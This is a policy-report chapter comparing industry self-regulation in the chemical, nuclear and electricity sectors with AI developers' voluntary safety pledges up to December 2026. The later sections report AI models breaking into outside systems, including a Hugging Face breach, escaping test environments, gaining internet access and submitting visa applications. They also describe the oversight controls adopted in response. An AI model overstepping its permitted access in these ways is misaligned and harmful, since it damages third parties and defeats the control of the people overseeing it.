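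The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, it required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox (2000) studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

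King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. US law requires larger plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release, so the researchers did not have to rely on the companies' self-assessments. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

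Members were dirtier than similar companies when the scheme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. In one model, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the code had no effect.

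These figures alone do not show that the code failed, because companies chose whether to join, and those that found pollution hardest to cut may have been the most eager for the association's protection. To account for this, King and Lenox adjusted for differences they could measure, such as size and how well known a company was. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between companies. In that second test, members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant, but the test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code did not help than that it did harm.

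Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve the problem by looking for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Economists call such a reason an instrument. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed. If many such plants become cleaner after joining, the code is probably the cause.

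In this first version, they found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. They later estimated, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution in that sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline.

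That estimate depends on the validity of its instrumental variables, one of which was whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. If long-standing members also had older plants that were harder to clean, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the code. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither team found that the code reduced pollution.

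### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

Responsible Care also covered plant safety, where the results look better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of a serious accident by 69.3 percent. They counted an accident as serious if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

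Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal law already required it to cut. A company with a high share had less to lose by accepting the code's commitments on pollution. Equipment that cleans a plant's air emissions should not affect whether a tank inside the plant explodes.

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants per year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
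| Members, model's estimate with the code | 1.32 |
| Members, model's estimate without the code | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. The code looks effective only because the model implies that members would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. Members' plants were more dangerous on average, but the model's correction for this is very large to base on 304 accidents, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, about a fifth of the main estimate of 2.99.

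If the code did prevent accidents, it was probably because companies pay for many of the accidents they cause. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, point out that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and that managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive. Under the code, chief executives had to sign safety reports and answer to other chief executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and a company may gain nothing from cutting emissions that the law does not limit. The code may therefore have reminded companies to do what was already in their interest without giving them a reason to spend money for their neighbours' benefit.

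The industry later strengthened the scheme. When critics publicised the pollution findings in 2002, its spokesman replied that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. King writes in a summary for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal government report, the research had a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

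Later studies do not support that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect of certification on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared how accidents changed after 2005 at members' and non-members' plants, 1,136 in all, and found no significant difference. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small improvement. But the auditors mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one without reducing its emissions.

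### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident recommended strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed history of the changes that followed, considers them a surprising success for self-regulation. The utilities were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have closed every plant.

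INPO is much more intrusive than Responsible Care. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched the staff deal with simulated emergencies. The team included permanent inspectors and people on loan from rival utilities, who knew what a well-run plant looked like and took ideas back to their own companies.

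Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO kept the grades from the public, which may have made the utilities more candid but left outsiders unable to check its work.

A bad grade also cost money, because the utilities insured their plants through a jointly owned company that charged less for plants with the best INPO grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and would probably have lost its insurance.

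The most severe penalty came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems, including workers asleep on the job, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The owner did not respond adequately, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as King and Lenox note when they compare INPO with Responsible Care.

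### How much credit INPO deserves

Since the 1980s, American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and workers have received much less radiation. The oil spill commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped". Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that when almost every company in an industry joins a scheme at the same time, researchers can't see what would have happened without it. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO did detect a bad plant at Peach Bottom and help to punish its managers, but nobody has measured how many accidents it prevented.

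Some critics doubt that the regulator was as fierce as Rees's phrase suggests. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987, the same year the NRC closed Peach Bottom, that the agency had given in to pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

INPO also missed problems, or failed to get them fixed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. According to Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor sooner. The regulator also failed to overcome the owner's wish to save money. The NRC had considered ordering an earlier shutdown for inspection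 but let the plant keep running for several more weeks.

The balance between INPO and the NRC is now changing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026) contains the transcript of a March 2026 discussion of this change between their leaders and the head of the industry's lobbying group. INPO's president said that INPO now monitors plants continuously and shares much more with the NRC than it did 13 years ago. An NRC official said that INPO had sometimes noticed a decline at a plant that still met every legal requirement.

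The NRC was considering lighter oversight because the plants had performed well for so long. This change may save money on checks that add little. But if the plants are safe partly because their managers fear the NRC, their good record is a poor reason to weaken its oversight. Everyone on the panel had an interest in presenting the system as a success.

### Electricity: from voluntary to mandatory standards

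Power companies share one network, so a fault at one can black out the customers of another. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 1965, the companies formed what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). It wrote standards for matters such as how much spare capacity to hold and how to train operators. Compliance was voluntary, and NERC could not fine anyone.

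This arrangement lasted for almost four decades, partly because most utilities had a local monopoly and could pass the cost of reliability on to their customers. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition. NERC concluded that companies competing on price would be less willing to follow voluntary rules. It asked Congress to make the rules binding, but Congress did not act.

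On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The alarm software in its control room had failed, so its operators did not realise what was happening. The fault spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint American and Canadian investigation found that FirstEnergy and the organisation coordinating the regional grid had violated several standards set by NERC, the electricity industry's self-regulator. FirstEnergy also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, so the same company had serious failures under both industries' self-regulators within about two years.

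Congress changed the law in 2005, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007. NERC still writes the standards, but a federal agency must approve them and can order changes. Companies can face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Under this supervised form of self-regulation, the industry's own experts still do most of the work.

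The United States has not had another spreading blackout as large as that of 2003. This is weak evidence that the new law works, because 38 years passed between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 under voluntary rules. Cold weather, a danger that NERC left to voluntary action, provides better evidence. After a freeze in 2011 shut down power stations in Texas, federal and NERC investigators urged owners to protect their equipment against cold, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. Some power stations still had no winter plan when a worse freeze came in February 2021. Millions of Texans lost power and more than 200 people died. Binding rules on cold weather took effect in 2023.

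### Does self-regulation need the threat of punishment?

King and Lenox concluded from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge each company. INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulator, had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an insurer, which Responsible Care lacked. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electric grid, is a particularly useful case because it operated first without penalties and then with them.

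From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbyist, wrote many of the American safety standards, and the government adopted them. The institute resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". INPO does not lobby, since the utilities leave that to a separate organisation.

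The accident results for Responsible Care are the best evidence that self-regulation can work without penalties from the industry body, because accidents may have fallen even though the association punished nobody. But chemical companies could be sued, fined by safety inspectors or charged more for insurance after an accident, so punishment from outside the scheme still mattered. An industry body may not need to impose penalties itself if somebody else already does.

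Some standards need no punishment because a company that ignores them mainly hurts itself. Fire hose couplings are an example. In 1904 a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore while crews from other cities had hoses that did not fit the local hydrants. Fire departments across the country used more than 600 kinds of coupling. Once an industry settles on one kind, a manufacturer gains little by making another.

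New industries often need shared standards before they can grow. A company will hesitate to build hydrogen pipelines, for example, if nobody has agreed on what makes one safe. At that stage, engineers in the industry usually know more than officials, and they can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Governments can later make the standard binding, as several American states did with the oil industry's rules for hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil and gas by cracking rock.

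This is a good argument for letting AI developers agree on shared vocabulary, common formats for reporting incidents and standard ways to test a model. But agreeing on a test does not stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly on it. That developer gains by breaking the rule, much as a chemical company gains by not buying cleaner equipment, so something other than coordination has to make companies act on the results.

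### What carries over to AI

There are few frontier developers, as there are few nuclear utilities, so their chief executives could meet in one room and question one another about their test results, as the utilities' executives do. Specialist developers are more numerous, like chemical companies. In 1990, only 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical companies in King and Lenox's data had joined Responsible Care, although those 130 owned about a third of the plants.

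Frontier developers compete with one another harder than nuclear utilities do. A utility in Georgia loses no customers when it teaches one in Illinois to run a reactor better, and regulators traditionally set both utilities' prices. A frontier developer that lends its best safety engineers to a rival may reveal how it trains its models. NERC's experience suggests that even an established voluntary system becomes harder to sustain once its members start to compete.

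AI also changes faster. A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so INPO could learn a lot from inspecting it every two years. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. Inspectors would need regular access while a company trains and tests its models, which is closer to INPO's current continuous monitoring. The standards would need frequent revision. The American Petroleum Institute reviews many of its standards only every five years unless the technology changes sooner.

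Harm from AI is harder to measure than pollution from chemical plants. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. AI developers have no measure of harm comparable to pounds of arsenic released. Some harms can be counted, such as intrusions into other companies' computers, but the count is of little use if only the most honest developers report them. A code for AI could therefore fail for years before anyone could prove it. This is less of a problem for specialist developers such as DeepHealth.

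Unlike nuclear plants and electric utilities, AI developers also compete with rivals overseas. Americans cannot buy electricity from a cheaper nuclear plant across an ocean, and NERC's standards cover the connected grid in both the United States and Canada. But an American AI developer that slows down for safety can lose customers to a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download. An American code would not bind the Chinese company, and an American penalty would affect it only if it wanted to do business in the United States.

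Nuclear power shows that operators in rival countries can sometimes accept common inspections. After Chernobyl in 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends experts to inspect one another's plants. Ho Nieh, chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recalled visiting Chinese plants while working for the association's Atlanta centre. But these operators were not competing for the same customers, and they had just seen how much an accident in one country could damage the industry in all the others.

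Insurance may be easier to copy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that the main frontier developers jointly own an insurer that covers only catastrophes. Each would have a financial reason to watch the others, because all of them would pay for one company's disaster, and the insurer could charge careless developers more. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, does not expect such an insurer to form without help and thinks the law would have to require developers to buy the coverage. Pricing it would also be difficult, because an AI insurer would have to judge the risk of disasters that have never happened, whereas the nuclear insurer can rely on INPO's grades and decades of records from similar reactors.

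## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept their word?

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have signed several joint safety pledges and founded an industry association. None of the joint pledges sets a penalty for breaking it.

| Pledge or body | What came before it | Who joined | What they promised | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The success of ChatGPT, public alarm and talk of new laws | Seven companies, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 | To test and secure models, share information and publish reports | Nobody directly, though the FTC can act against deceptive claims |
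| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | The White House commitments, which included joining such a body | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta in May 2024 | To share information and develop safety practices | The forum, which has no legal authority over its members |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A series of government summits on AI safety | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too risky | Each company judges itself |
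| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 29 September 2026 | AI models' intrusions into outside computer systems, and calls to slow down | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | To set up internal controls, internal and external checks, and a board committee | Nobody formally, though a White House task force has agreed deadlines |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | A meeting called by King Charles in September | Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | To keep humans in control and accountable, and share benefits fairly | Nobody |

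Companies have also made smaller promises. In New Delhi in February 2026, frontier developers and Indian AI companies agreed to study how people use AI and to test models in more languages, according to Financial Express' *FIRMS MAKE FRONTIER AI IMPACT COMMITMENTS* (2026). The pledge covers research and does not require any company to hold back a product.

### The White House commitments of 2023

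OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following spring Congress was holding hearings on AI, and prominent researchers were warning that it might cause human extinction. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* called the companies' voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to follow them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. So they knew when they signed that the government wanted laws, although no bill was close to passing.

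Some of the promises are specific enough to check. For example, companies agreed to give access to a model's weights only to staff who need them for their work. Other promises are very loose. A company that promises to "work toward" sharing information could claim success after one meeting.

The commitments also covered less than they seemed to, because those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. A company that never built such a model could ignore several of the eight commitments without breaking its word.

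Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them, the commitments covered any new model more powerful than the company's existing best. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) acknowledged that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, but it listed essentially the same promises for everyone.

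### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

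The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
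| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models, or have people try to make them behave dangerously | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives 17 percent for protecting model weights. The difference comes from Palantir, which receives full marks in the detailed scores but none in the text.

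The 92 percent score for the top commitment overstates the industry's performance, because many companies earned those points by not making audio or images. Without that commitment, the overall average falls from 53 to about 47 percent.

Companies were best at keeping promises that also helped their business. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming for every danger on the White House's list, and only those two shared non-public information with the government, under agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

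The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed in September. Leaving out the points for audio and images lowers the averages to about 64 and 37 percent and widens the gap.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum also did much better than the other companies, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent. This largely repeats the comparison between July and September signatories, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37 percent, below the September group's average. Signing early may therefore matter less than being a large frontier developer, although Inflection's score may reflect the loss of most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

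Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The commitments were written with general-purpose developers in mind, and a company that mostly uses other companies' models has few model weights to protect. Low scores for Adobe or Salesforce are therefore poor evidence that more specialised companies care less about safety, because the commitments may simply not have suited them. The researchers recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role.

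### What public documents can and cannot show

A company can score zero and still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well, for example, has good reason to keep the details secret.

A point does not prove much either, because it rests on the company's own description of its practices. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did reject some claims. For example, they did not accept Salesforce's programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, because the company had not stated that it covered its AI systems.

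All 30 questions also have equal weight, so a reward scheme for hackers counts as much as red-teaming for biological weapons. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic comes from a single question.

A high score also cannot show that signing changed anything. OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before the White House announced the commitments. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that did not sign. King and Lenox had both kinds of data for chemical companies. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

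A promise is easier to judge when it contains a number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist.

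### Company frameworks and the Seoul summit

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what a model can do. For example, if tests showed that a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stronger protections against theft and misuse before releasing it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

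At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents agreed to publish such frameworks. They included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They also made the strongest promise in the record, at least on paper. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary, who said that companies had promised not to build or release a model "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

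Under the pledge, each company decides for itself how much risk is too much, which tests to run and whether a model has passed. Because the pledge sets no common threshold, a developer could release a dangerous model and still claim to have kept its word.

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies joined after the summit and that twelve companies have published a framework. If all twelve are signatories, eight of the 20 signatories have not published one, which was the simplest thing they promised.

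Some of the companies that did publish were late. The Seoul signatories had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, but xAI had only a draft by then and did not finish its own until August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety testing. Google said it had honoured its commitments.

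The frameworks have sometimes made a company take extra precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological-weapons threshold. A company that wanted to avoid those protections could have treated the uncertain test results as a pass.

### Why Anthropic gave up its guarantee

Anthropic's policy originally included a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not be sure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

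The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. According to Time magazine, it still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

OpenAI had already revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same competition by cutting the time it spent on safety tests before release.

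The repeated game in an earlier section would predict Anthropic's reason, since a developer that tests alone gets nothing. But every frontier developer can give the same reason. If Anthropic and OpenAI each refuse to stop because of the other, neither will stop, even if both are sincere. The original promise also had no commitment device, so Anthropic could rewrite it.

The change can be defended, because a promise that a company does not expect to keep misleads the public, and openly retracting it at least lets customers and legislators respond. But the retraction weakens any argument that relies on unilateral guarantees, because it came from the developer that had done the most to build its reputation on them.

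### The incidents of mid-2026

In mid-2026, an OpenAI model acting on its own broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that this breach started the latest push for safety. He also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier.

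Other developers soon disclosed similar events. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during tests, and Meta reported one in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

Before these incidents, developers and their critics mostly argued about what models might do if they got out of control. The incidents left identifiable victims who had lawyers. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the model acting autonomously does not excuse the company.

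The lead sponsors of three state laws called the models' behaviour in these incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published on 3 September 2026.

Many employees of AI developers wanted a slower pace. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed the staff statement that chatbot subscribers later cited in their antitrust suit, according to a copy of the list posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their careers.

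The incidents did not lead to a federal law. President Trump still opposed one, and according to Duball the Speaker of the House said that technological change had made Congress's earlier proposals obsolete.

### The Joint Commitment and the Dumfries House Principles

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

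Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

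Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed this route to an industry standard but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

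The accord had no deadlines at first. In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, to follow up on the accord. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. It also told developers to report incidents and warned them that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

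In December the companies and the task force agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

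These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023, because each company has promised to have an auditor by New Year's Day. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, who checks controls that the company designed. Responsible Care's outside auditors, who mainly checked management systems, made no clear difference. AI auditors could do better if they ran their own tests on the models and published the results, but the accord doesn't require them to do either.

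The Dumfries House Principles require less of developers. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and confidential talks followed. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports ten principles, including that developers will make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep it under human control. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the talks took place amid growing concern about whether people can keep control of AI.

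It is unclear whom the principles bind. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as contributors. The foundation, which ran the talks, did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation, but hopes the principles will help people judge their choices about AI. They may do so, but they set no test that a company could fail.

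### The costly restraint of 2026

Developers also restricted their own work in 2026 when no joint pledge specifically required it. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

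Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because of the model's hacking ability. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

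Anthropic was now slowing down unilaterally, nine months after it had argued against unilateral promises. The two positions are compatible, because a company that slows down by choice can speed up again whenever it likes without breaking a promise. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up time for safety, but rivals and the public cannot rely on it to do so again.

OpenAI's September pause is harder to interpret because it could have been meant to protect the public, the company, or both. OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over one escape and had an obvious interest in preventing another.

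Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay in December would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about a twentieth of the delay's length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. A single developer can therefore bear most of the burden of a delay while postponing dangerous capabilities very little.

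That figure measures only when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal or misuse, the delay could reduce harm without changing when those capabilities arrive.

### Proposals for a shared limit

A delay would be more effective if every frontier developer joined it. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

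Such an agreement needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each one a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers could agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a chosen set of texts without first showing that their safeguards were good enough.

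This would partly solve the problem that rivals cannot see one another's conduct, because an auditor could measure perplexity in a standard way. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task such as hacking without improving how well it predicts text in general.

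The proposal goes further than any of the joint pledges because it would restrict what companies build. That also makes it riskier under antitrust law, which is already a concern in discussions of a joint slowdown.

### Industry bodies for frontier developers and specialists

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum within days of accepting the White House commitments. The forum runs a fund for safety research and a scheme for sharing information, and has working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks. Its technical reports help members put their safety frameworks into practice.

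Thomas points out that the forum has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. As of April 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) was the only major frontier developer outside it. SpaceXAI later signed the Joint Commitment, but forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not, so no single arrangement covers all the leading American companies.

Specialist industry bodies deal with narrower problems. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the driver meant to supervise it was watching a television programme. Ford, General Motors, Toyota and the engineering body SAE launched the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium in April 2019. That November it published its first recommended practice, on choosing, training and supervising test drivers. Later ones covered what data a car should record for investigators and how it should interact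 with emergency services.

Engineers can use guidance this specific, and competing companies lose little by following it. But the consortium cannot take an unsafe car off the road. California did that when it suspended the permits of Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, a founding member of the consortium.

The Coalition for Health AI brings American hospitals and universities together with technology companies. It designed a model card, a short document that lists a medical AI tool's purpose, the data its developer used and its known risks. In 2025 the coalition published guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the two planned a voluntary certification programme.

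The coalition's members include buyers, which gives it an advantage over the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all developers. The coalition cannot fine a developer, but a hospital can refuse to buy an X-ray tool that lacks a model card.

Including large buyers and sellers creates a risk of conflicts of interest. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected to the coalition's proposed network of laboratories for testing medical AI because large hospitals and technology companies might end up judging smaller competitors' products. Nobody appears to have measured whether the coalition or the vehicle consortium has reduced harm.

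### Do pledges follow laws, incidents or conviction?

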